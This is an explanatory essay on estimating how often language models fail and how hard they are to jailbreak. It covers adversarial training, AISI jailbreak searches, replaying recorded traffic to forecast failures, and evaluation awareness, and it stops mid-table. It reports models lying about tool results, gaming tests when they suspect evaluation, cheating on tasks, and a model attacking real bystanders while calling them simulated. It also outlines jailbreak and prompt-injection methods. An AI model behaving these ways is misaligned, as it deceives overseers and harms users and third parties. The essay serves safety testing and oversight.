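Almost any model has a tiny chance of giving a bad answer to any query. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove something stronger: under certain assumptions, there is a query that makes bad behaviour the model's normal behaviour. They treat the model as a mixture of two components,

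P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any query arrives. The components could correspond to different sources in the training text, some toxic and some polite. A score from −1 to +1 rates how well each sentence behaves.

The text of a query changes the weights. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the bad component after a query s are

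odds(s) = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

If s consists of sentences typical of the bad component, each sentence tends to raise the odds. Wolf and colleagues assume that the logarithm of the odds rises by more than β per sentence on average. The two components then have equal weight after about log(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees that a query of

n = (1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences can bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds.

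With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, the query must be about 4.9 sentences long. If further safety training cut α to one in a trillion, the query would have to be about 6.3 sentences long, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only about 1.4 sentences. Other defences also lengthen the query without ruling it out. Sampling 100 answers and returning only the best-behaved one adds about 0.9 sentences in this example. With a protective system prompt, the required length grows in proportion to the prompt's length. In a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and favour the good component, so the attacker has to write more.

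The theorem applies only if the bad component stays bad whatever the query and the text of a query can favour one component over the other. A model that fails at random one time in a thousand on every query doesn't meet the second condition, since no wording changes its odds of failing. The theorem also doesn't cover a model from which training has completely removed the bad behaviour, or a separate program that checks the answers.

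Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, an open model with safety training. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so they used a copy trained to behave badly in its place. Text from the copy made the original model misbehave after about three sentences, close to the length their formula predicted. They also estimated that β was five times as large after safety training as before it. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out once a query points towards it. If β rises fivefold, an α of one in a thousand would have to fall to one in 10¹⁵ to keep the required query equally long.

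The theorem limits the length of the query but not the time needed to find it. An attacker who could only draw text from the original model would need about 1/α draws to get one from the bad component, or a billion draws for a query five sentences long. Wolf and colleagues avoided this work by training the copy, which requires access to the model's weights or to a similar model. Testers have to measure how much work a search takes for anyone without that access.

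### Redwood's injury classifier

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to build a story-writing system that would never introduce an injury to a character. One language model reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. A smaller model, the classifier, then estimates the probability that the new sentence introduces an injury. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system discards the sentence and generates another. The system fails when the classifier accepts a sentence that introduces an injury.

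Because the system could always draw another sentence, the researchers could set the threshold at only about 0.2%. The classifier then rejected around a quarter of the harmless sentences, but people who compared filtered and unfiltered stories found them about equally good. Redwood estimated that 0.003% of the filtered sentences still contained an injury, compared with 2.5% of the unfiltered ones.

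The researchers then used adversarial training, which means searching for failures and training the model on them. Their version had these steps:

1. **Train a first classifier.** They used 166,210 snippets of fan fiction, each with a label from human contractors. About 10% contained an injury.
2. **Search for failures.** Contractors wrote snippets in a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they thought somebody got hurt and the score was below 5%.
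3. **Label the results.** Contractors decided whether each submission really described an injury. The researchers counted "unsure" as an injury, to make the classifier cautious.
4. **Retrain** on the old and new snippets together.
5. **Search again**, this time for failures of the retrained classifier, and repeat.

The researchers searched for adversarial snippets in three rounds. In the first, people wrote 1,492 training snippets by hand. In the second, GPT-3 produced another 12,514 by paraphrasing the earlier finds. In the third, contractors wrote 4,904 with the help of a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed an equal number of ordinary snippets each time.

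Ziegler and colleagues measured how long contractors took on average to find a failure, with and without the tool. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| | First classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure, but it made no clear difference on a random test of 100,033 new snippets. Of the 2,447 snippets that contained an injury, every version of the classifier missed two or three. Two misses are compatible with an expected number from about 0.2 to 7, so even this large test could not have detected a halving of the failure rate.

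Redwood initially compared the cost of searching with the tool to that of random sampling. At a failure rate of 0.003%, finding one failure by random sampling would take about 30,000 labelled samples and $10,000. A contractor with the tool found one in 13 minutes, for about $8. One reader objected that this was not a fair test of the tool, because contractors without it would also do far better than random sampling. The later measurements confirmed this. At the same hourly rate, a search without the tool costs about $12, around 800 times cheaper than sampling. Most of the saving therefore comes from searching for failures deliberately, and the tool cuts the cost by a further factor of about 1.5.

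The two figures also refer to different failures. Contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences the story-writing model would almost never produce, so some of the classifier failures they found might never have come up when the whole system ran.

### Repairing the found cases and missing their neighbours

Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz, reassessed the project a few months later in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He concluded that the work fell well short of its goal and regretted the positive tone of the first announcement. After the paper came out, a team member spent about 40 minutes with the tool and found a blatant failure. The classifier accepted a new sentence in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, giving it a 0.10% probability of being an injury.

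Training on found failures corrects the model on those examples but may not correct it on similar ones. Suppose a model's failures fall into 100 equally large groups, searchers find examples from 50 of them, and training repairs those 50 completely. If the searchers come across groups at random, their next failure will take twice as long to find on average, so a doubled search time can mean that half of the failures remain. If they instead found the groups that were easiest for them, people who query the model differently might notice no improvement.

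In Redwood's case, dmz suspects that the classifier learned to recognize the style of the contractors' snippets. It could then flag more text that looked like an attack without getting better at recognizing injuries. The contractors were also told to push the score as low as possible while keeping the injury, so most of their snippets were borderline. In one, a character only hints that someone's throat was cut the day before. Such cases provided little training signal for improving on blatant ones.

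Many contractors found a simple trick and used it repeatedly. The researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting snippets with the tool, so the same tricks kept working. The small classifier may also have been unable to learn much from these examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it still classified over 99% of the tool-assisted snippets in a validation set as harmless, although most contained injuries.

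Some evidence suggests that the repairs extended beyond the found cases. Classifiers from the first two rounds were already harder to break with the tool, even though it had not yet contributed any training data. The final classifier also caught most of the snippets that had fooled earlier versions. Snippets that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so the remaining failures were mostly old ones that training had missed.

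The small size of the improvement is more disappointing. Ten doublings would lengthen the 13-minute search to about nine days of continuous work, but the first doubling is probably the easiest to achieve. dmz proposes rewarding searchers for finding the most blatant failures and retraining after many small batches, so that each trick soon stops working.

### Adversarial training with an automated attacker

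OpenAI has since taken frequent retraining much further by replacing the human searchers with a model. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an attacker trained alongside a group of defending models. The attacker earned a reward for causing a failure, and the defenders earned one for resisting while still completing their original task. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new kinds of failure. OpenAI then used the trained attacker to help train GPT-5.6.

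These failures are mainly prompt injections, in which text from a web page, an email or a user overrides the instructions the model should follow. In a test on GPT-5.1, the automated attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. After training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the attacker's direct injections. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of this kind, it failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier.

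At 0.05% per attempt, an attacker has a 39% chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts. The 0.05% figure also comes from the same attacker that OpenAI used in training, which is comparable to testing Redwood's classifier only on snippets from the contractors who supplied its training data.

Tests of the next model, GPT-6 Astra, allow a rough comparison between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. The first row of the table comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the other rows come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

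| Test | Before | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak tests, share not refused | 41% | 8.5% |
| OpenAI's automated injections hidden in outside text, share that succeed | 3.77% | 0.21% |
| Outside company's collection of injections, at least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

Failures fell 18-fold against OpenAI's own automated attacks but only about threefold in the last row, where the attacks came from public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan. Part of the gap comes from how failures are counted. If all the scenarios were equally hard, the Gray Swan figures would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt, a 3.5-fold improvement. The scenarios also differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is what one would expect if training helps most against attacks like those used in training. The first row probably makes the new model look better than it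 is, since OpenAI notes that attacker models wrote its fixed jailbreak tests specifically to break earlier models.

OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that it had kept out of training and that could adapt over several turns. It measured the chance that the model gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, which is one minus the aggregate risk. Astra did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of general improvement than any score against the attacker used in training. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) also found that models that resist nearly all fixed attacks can still fail against adaptive ones.

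### Hours of expert search

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures search effort in hours of expert work. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work across a range of malicious requests to one system. These are harder to find than the single failures that Redwood's contractors sought. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the testers broke the first in ten minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The second took them over seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

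AISI has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems answered nearly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. The later system took more effort to break, but an attacker who succeeded got about as much from it.

Progress has also been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others. It gives a time of around ten minutes for kinds of request that companies defend against less heavily. A company's best result on biological misuse is therefore weak evidence of how well its model resists other kinds of misuse.

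Cybersecurity requests are an important case because many are legitimate. According to The Decoder, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify the final version.

Repairs to the next model, like Redwood's, seem not to have reliably covered cases similar to the ones repaired. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further searching to find similar ones.

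### What raised the cost

AISI attributes the improved resistance to biological misuse to companies training models to reason about safety rules, adding separate programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and putting more effort into finding and fixing jailbreaks. Because the stronger systems had several of these changes at once, the jump from ten minutes to seven hours doesn't show how much each one contributed.

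A model's general ability contributed little to its resistance to attack. Across models in a public attack competition, AISI found an R² of 0.097 between resistance and scores on a difficult science test, so the scores accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. A more capable model can even be easier to break if it can process inputs that the program monitoring it can't. According to AISI, the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much work the company puts into them.

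There is little evidence on how reasoning time affects the search for failures. OpenAI says that reasoning helps its models resist attempts to get around safety rules, but does not report in its system card how the effort needed to find failures changes when a model reasons for longer. In a small example from the discussion under dmz's post, Quintin Pope gave GPT-3 the snippet about the exploding eyes. The model missed the injury when Pope asked directly, but found it after going through the text step by step. Nate Thomas of Redwood replied that the snippet came from an attack on a different model, and that the useful question was how easily the same tools could find failures in the new one. Pope answered that GPT-3 had also failed without the reasoning, so the reasoning did correct something. Neither of them had tested how easily a search could find failures in GPT-3 when it reasoned step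 by step.

Separate checks have the clearest effect on ordinary queries. Redwood's classifier, for example, cut the rate of injurious sentences by a factor of about 800 before any adversarial training, but contractors could still find a failure in 13 minutes. Strict filtering also did unusually little harm in this case, because one harmless sentence could replace another. When a user wants help with a particular piece of code, rejecting a quarter of the harmless answers would make the product nearly useless. OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity.

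Models with public weights provide indirect evidence that separate checks also slow down an attacker. Anyone who runs such a model can switch off the checks and remove its trained refusals with little effort. AISI broke these models much faster than the best-defended closed ones. This comparison again doesn't separate the effect of the checks from that of the trained refusals, but it shows that a search time measured on a company's servers no longer applies once the weights are public.

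It is also harder to decide what counts as breaking a system with several layers of defense. Anthropic describes the safety classifiers on Claude Fable 5 as separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. An attack can get past the model's refusals and still be stopped by a classifier, or get past both and produce nothing useful. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, public information. Anthropic has since drafted a scale for rating how severe jailbreaks are. Without an agreed scale, two testers can report very different search times for the same system because they stopped at different kinds of failure.

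### How to read a search time

The time needed to find a successful attack depends on the searcher as well as the system. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. In similar tests, Anthropic gave government testers its classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks. Such scores can guide a search, as the score did in the five-word example. Outsiders without them would probably need longer than AISI's experts. But outsiders can share what they find, and the first system in AISI's comparison took ten minutes to break because someone had already published a weakness.

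The number of attempts on the real system can also understate the work behind an attack. OpenAI's automated attacker practised on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. It then achieved all three goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. A company that limits attempts per user would not have seen the practice runs. Expert hours may also become a less useful measure as searches are automated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that finds universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems, so computing costs will matter more.

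A single search gives a very uncertain estimate of the average search time. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours, at 95% confidence. Redwood's averages are much more precise because contractors found many failures. To show that a repair has doubled the average search time, a tester therefore needs several independent searches before and after the repair, with the same tools and the same definition of a failure.

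A search that finds no adversarial queries still gives a lower bound on the average time needed to find one. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, thirty hours of searching without success implies, with 95% confidence, that the average is above ten hours. This bound applies only to searchers with the same skill and methods, and after release a thousand such people searching at once would complete ten hours of searching in 36 seconds.

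## Predicting failures after release from traffic recorded before it

Most people who encounter a failure weren't looking for one, and a developer can't estimate how often this will happen from how long an expert takes to find a failure. A more direct way is to give the new model the conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI for several ChatGPT models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, then compared their forecasts with what happened after release.

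### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Deployment simulation, as they call the method, has five steps:

1. **Sample recent conversations.** Pick user messages at random from traffic with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. **Generate a new answer** to each one with the candidate model.
3. **Audit the answers.** An automated program looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
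4. **Freeze the graders and forecast.** Fix the grader's instructions for each kind of failure, including any new ones from the audit. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check after release.** Run the same graders on real traffic with the new model.

Freezing the graders stops the developer from redefining a failure once the results come in. If D_old and D_new are the query distributions before and after release, and p(x) is the new model's elicitation probability, then

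forecast = Σₓ D_old(x) · p(x)

actual failure rate = Σₓ D_new(x) · p(x)

The failure rate on traffic recorded before release matches the rate after release if users keep asking for much the same things. Recorded queries already come in the right proportions, so the tester doesn't have to reweight them, as they would with model-written queries.

The method replaces only one answer per conversation, so the earlier answers still come from the old model. The conversation might have gone differently with the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

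The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven were disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of deception, such as lying about a tool's results. GPT-5 did the grading. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

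Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 publicly before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts after the release but before looking at the results. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect.

### How close the forecasts came

The first comparison was with OpenAI's usual test, a set of "challenging prompts" from real traffic that had made earlier models fail. When the rate of a failure rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

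These percentages come from the same 13 cases, pooled over three releases. Deployment simulation was right on 12 and the challenging prompts on 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where neither the old nor the new model failed on any prompt, so the test did not predict a direction of change. On the other ten cases, deployment simulation was right on 9 and the challenging prompts on 7. Deployment simulation still looks better, mainly because it can detect changes that a small set of hard prompts misses, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest.

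OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of actual rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 failures per 100,000 answers, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers.

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
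|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast that lying about tools would triple is the kind of warning a developer would want before a release. The worst miss is in the last row, calculator hacking, where the model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as forecast. The forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged answers in a replay of 200,000 conversations. The true rate would have produced about 70, which is too large a difference to be sampling error.

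Both the forecasts and the "actual" rates depend on the same graders, so comparing them shows only that the method can predict what the graders will flag. A grader that wrongly flags one good answer in 10,000 adds 10 per 100,000 to both figures, which is more than the whole measured rate for extremism or self-harm. The forecast would then look accurate even if most of the flags were false.

The automated audit for new kinds of failure has had one real test, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it in a simulated deployment before that release. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers. This assumes that the audit detects every kind with at least ten examples in the sample, which one past success supports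 only weakly. The method cannot detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so those require the sampling methods described earlier.

### Why assuming no change did as well

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Deployment simulation did not beat this forecast overall for GPT-5.4. Simulation was closer on 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two thirds of the time (p = 0.66).

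The rates of many kinds of failure hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and for those it is hard to predict better than by reusing the GPT-5.2 rate. The simulation also has biases that add error even when nothing has changed. It was more accurate than the earlier rate for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't choose the better method for each.

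The scoring rule also matters. If the grader flags K of N answers, a forecast p receives the penalty

−(1/N) · [K · log p + (N − K) · log(1 − p)]

This rule gives common failures more weight, so simulation lost more points on fabricated facts, where its forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking, where it was off by a factor of 21. Per 1,000 answers, simulation scored 1.00 points worse than the no-change forecast on fabricated facts, 0.57 worse on calculator hacking, and 0.97 better on lying about tools. Across all 20 kinds of failure, it scored 0.65 points worse, but it would have beaten the no-change forecast if fabricated facts were excluded.

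The comparison is fragile, because one error in that same row was enough to put simulation in the lead. The researchers had first entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the results and corrected it, although the correction counted against their method.

There were only 20 kinds of failure, and only one release was forecast without knowledge of the outcome, so we can conclude little more than that the two forecasts tied. It would be sensible to report both and examine most closely the failures where they disagree.

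### An unrealistic replay and changed traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use or because users have started sending different queries. After the release, Williams and colleagues could separate these by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (old traffic, replayed / new traffic, replayed) × (new traffic, replayed / new traffic, real)

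The first ratio measures the effect of changed traffic, since both of its terms use the same model and replay. The second measures how unrealistic the replay is. The two effects can cancel. If the replay halves the rate of a failure and the old traffic doubles it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

The worst errors came mostly from the replay. If the replay had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so the replay must account for at least a factor of eight in the error on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the software serving real users, and they have since fixed the discrepancy.

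A developer can do part of this check before release by having the current model respond again to its own recorded conversations. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in such a replay and 56.0 in real use. Correcting the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to about 54, closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same correction makes the forecast for sexual content worse, lowering it from 92 to 81 when the real rate was 110. A large gap between the replayed and real rates is therefore a reason to distrust a forecast, but correcting for that gap doesn't reliably improve the forecast.

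Replays are hardest to make realistic when the model acts through tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and those files will have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the damage the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

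To measure realism, they showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no such help and 49.5% of the time when it had all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that GPT-5.4 could not tell them apart. When GPT-5.4 was also the model in the replay, its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched those in real use. OpenAI has kept using the method for its coding agents, and its system card for GPT-6 Astra includes forecasts from replayed Codex traffic.

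### How old the conversations can be

The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations recorded between December 11 and the end of January, and the researchers checked them against traffic from March 12 to 26. The conversations were about six to fifteen weeks older than that traffic, and some came from the winter holidays, when people may use ChatGPT differently.

Failure rates can change considerably in that time even if the model stays the same. For the typical kind of failure, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next, though the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also edited its system prompts and other settings during these periods, so the variation isn't all due to users. Williams and colleagues used conversations from the whole period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. They have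 not yet tested this directly.

To test a much longer gap, they replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used in their criticism of forecasting. WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time.

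An extra error of about 40% is surprisingly small for conversations that are two to three years old. WildChat's users also differ from ChatGPT's, so age accounts for only some of the gap. The 40% is an average, and errors vary greatly between kinds of failure. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to two earlier models and found errors about 37 times as large for six kinds of failure related to tools and long tasks as for the rest. A few extreme misses could account for much of that ratio. Larger errors on these failures still make sense, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

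Old queries therefore seem good enough for predicting failures in ordinary chat, but poor for anything people have only recently begun to do with models. Recent traffic has the same limit when a release adds a major new ability, because nobody could have used that ability in the recorded conversations. Changed traffic had a modest effect in this study, but the study compared four fairly similar models.

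WildChat's main advantage is that anyone can use it. A model's written reasoning helps in judging whether the model deceived someone, but outside testers usually can't see that reasoning. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the grader, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Leaked questions and outdated answers

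Dates also matter for tests with fixed questions. If a question was online with its answer before training ended, the model may have memorized the answer, and a correct response then says little about similar questions. Let ℓ be the share of test questions that leaked, f the failure rate on new questions of the same kind, and f_leak the rate on leaked ones. The measured rate is

(1 − ℓ) · f + ℓ · f_leak

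If a model fails on 1% of new questions and never on leaked ones, a test in which half the questions leaked will show a failure rate of 0.5%. The underestimate can be much larger when failures cluster on a few hard questions. People discuss trick questions online because models get them wrong, so the questions that would have exposed a weakness are among the most likely to leak.

A tester can look for leaks by comparing a model's performance on questions written before and after the end of its training. This takes many questions when failures are rare. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% and a 2% failure rate, the tester needs about 2,300 questions from each period. It is also difficult to ensure that the newer questions are as hard as the older ones. The tester could change the names and numbers in old questions instead of waiting for new ones, but a model may do worse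 on an altered version simply because it is less common, as McCoy and colleagues found with ciphers.

Replayed conversations can also leak into the training data of the model being tested. Newer models may have been trained on WildChat, which is public. The recent conversations came from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so a developer has to keep the test conversations out of the candidate model's training data.

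Events after the end of training cause the opposite problem. The model learned a fact correctly, and the fact then changed. If facts of some kind change at random at a rate of c per year, the share that is out of date after t years is

1 − e^(−ct)

For an office that changes hands every four years on average, c is 0.25, and 22% of the remembered answers are wrong after one year. If such questions make up 1% of queries, they add about 0.2 percentage points to the failure rate. That is far more than most of the failures in the table above contribute, and a test whose answer key dates from the same time as the training text would not detect these errors.

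An outdated answer key can also lower a good model's score. If a model searches the web and gives the new officeholder's name, the grader will mark it wrong. The simplest precaution is to date every answer that could change and recheck those answers on the day of the test. Replaying old traffic doesn't solve the problem, because people who wrote in January were asking about the world as it was in January.

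### Tests that models recognize

Replayed conversations have another advantage over written tests: models seem unable to tell them from real use. Williams and colleagues used three measures to compare GPT-5.2's evaluation awareness on real traffic, replays of its own traffic and ordinary tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished transcript and judged whether it came from a test. Other programs searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, or for any reasoning about who might be checking its work, which the researchers call metagaming.

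| Source of the queries | Judged to be a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
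| AIME (public mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The judge recognized private tests as easily as public ones, so it didn't need to remember leaked questions. In its reasoning, it mostly cited the format, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model informally or asking for help with school assignments.

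GPT-5.2 is now about a year old, and evaluation awareness changes quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that the properties that let people oversee AI systems were generally weakening. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, says that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

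That figure is high, but it comes from a single test, and considering the possibility isn't the same as believing it. Written reasoning can also understate awareness. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model's figures were 72% and 11%, so a developer who counted only the disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling.

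### How recognition changes the measured failure rate

Awareness makes a test misleading only if it changes what the model does. If w is the share of test queries on which the model suspects a test, the measured failure rate is

w · f_aware + (1 − w) · f_unaware

Suppose a model misbehaves on 2% of queries when it suspects a test and on 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test on 96% of test queries and 5% of queries in real use, the misbehavior rate measured in the test is 2.3%, while the rate in real use is 9.6%.

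A larger test does not fix this. If the model never fails while suspicious, only the other 4% of queries are informative. After 300,000 answers without a failure, that leaves 12,000 informative queries, so the 95% upper limit on the model's failure rate when it is not suspicious is about 0.025%. The rule of three would give 0.001% if all 300,000 were informative.

Several experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it had the opposite effect. It also cites Anthropic's experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where suppressing internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

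Other evidence points the opposite way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behavior in OpenAI's safety tests for agents with their behavior when facing comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated the wrong purpose for the test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it a purpose raised success rates substantially when that purpose was correct and lowered them substantially when it was wrong.

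This may explain the seemingly conflicting result of an experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what it was testing. A model that is told its behaviour is being measured can infer that it shouldn't cheat, whereas one that takes the test to be about finishing the task may take more risks than in real work. The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

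The bias can go in either direction, so a developer can't correct for it with a standard allowance and has to measure its size on each model. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 partly does this. It reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card gives little idea of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Running the same test with and without a statement of its purpose would be a simple first check, and comparing its results with replayed traffic would be a better one.

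Models can also believe they are in a test when real people are at risk. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task, by tampering with software they might use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

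## How the time of release changes the failure rate users see

Developers repair many failures they find in testing, so the model users get depends partly on how long testing lasted. A fault is a weakness that produces failures on some set of queries until someone repairs it. Since the 1970s, software engineers have studied how reliability improves as testers find and repair faults. Their results help explain why a product can look unreliable in its first week and dependable a few months later. These results apply less well to language models than to ordinary programs, because developers often repair a model by retraining it, which can change its answers to any query.

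### What remains after testing and repair

Suppose fault i causes a failure at a rate of rᵢ per query, and developers repair it as soon as they see one. The chance that it survives t test queries is (1 − rᵢ)ᵗ, which is close to exp(−rᵢt) when rᵢ is small. Only surviving faults cause failures, so the expected failure rate is

f(t) = Σᵢ rᵢ · exp(−rᵢt)

The table shows a model with three faults.

| Test queries so far | From the fault at 1 in 100 | From the fault at 1 in 10,000 | From the fault at 1 in a million | Expected failure rate |
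|---|---|---|---|---|
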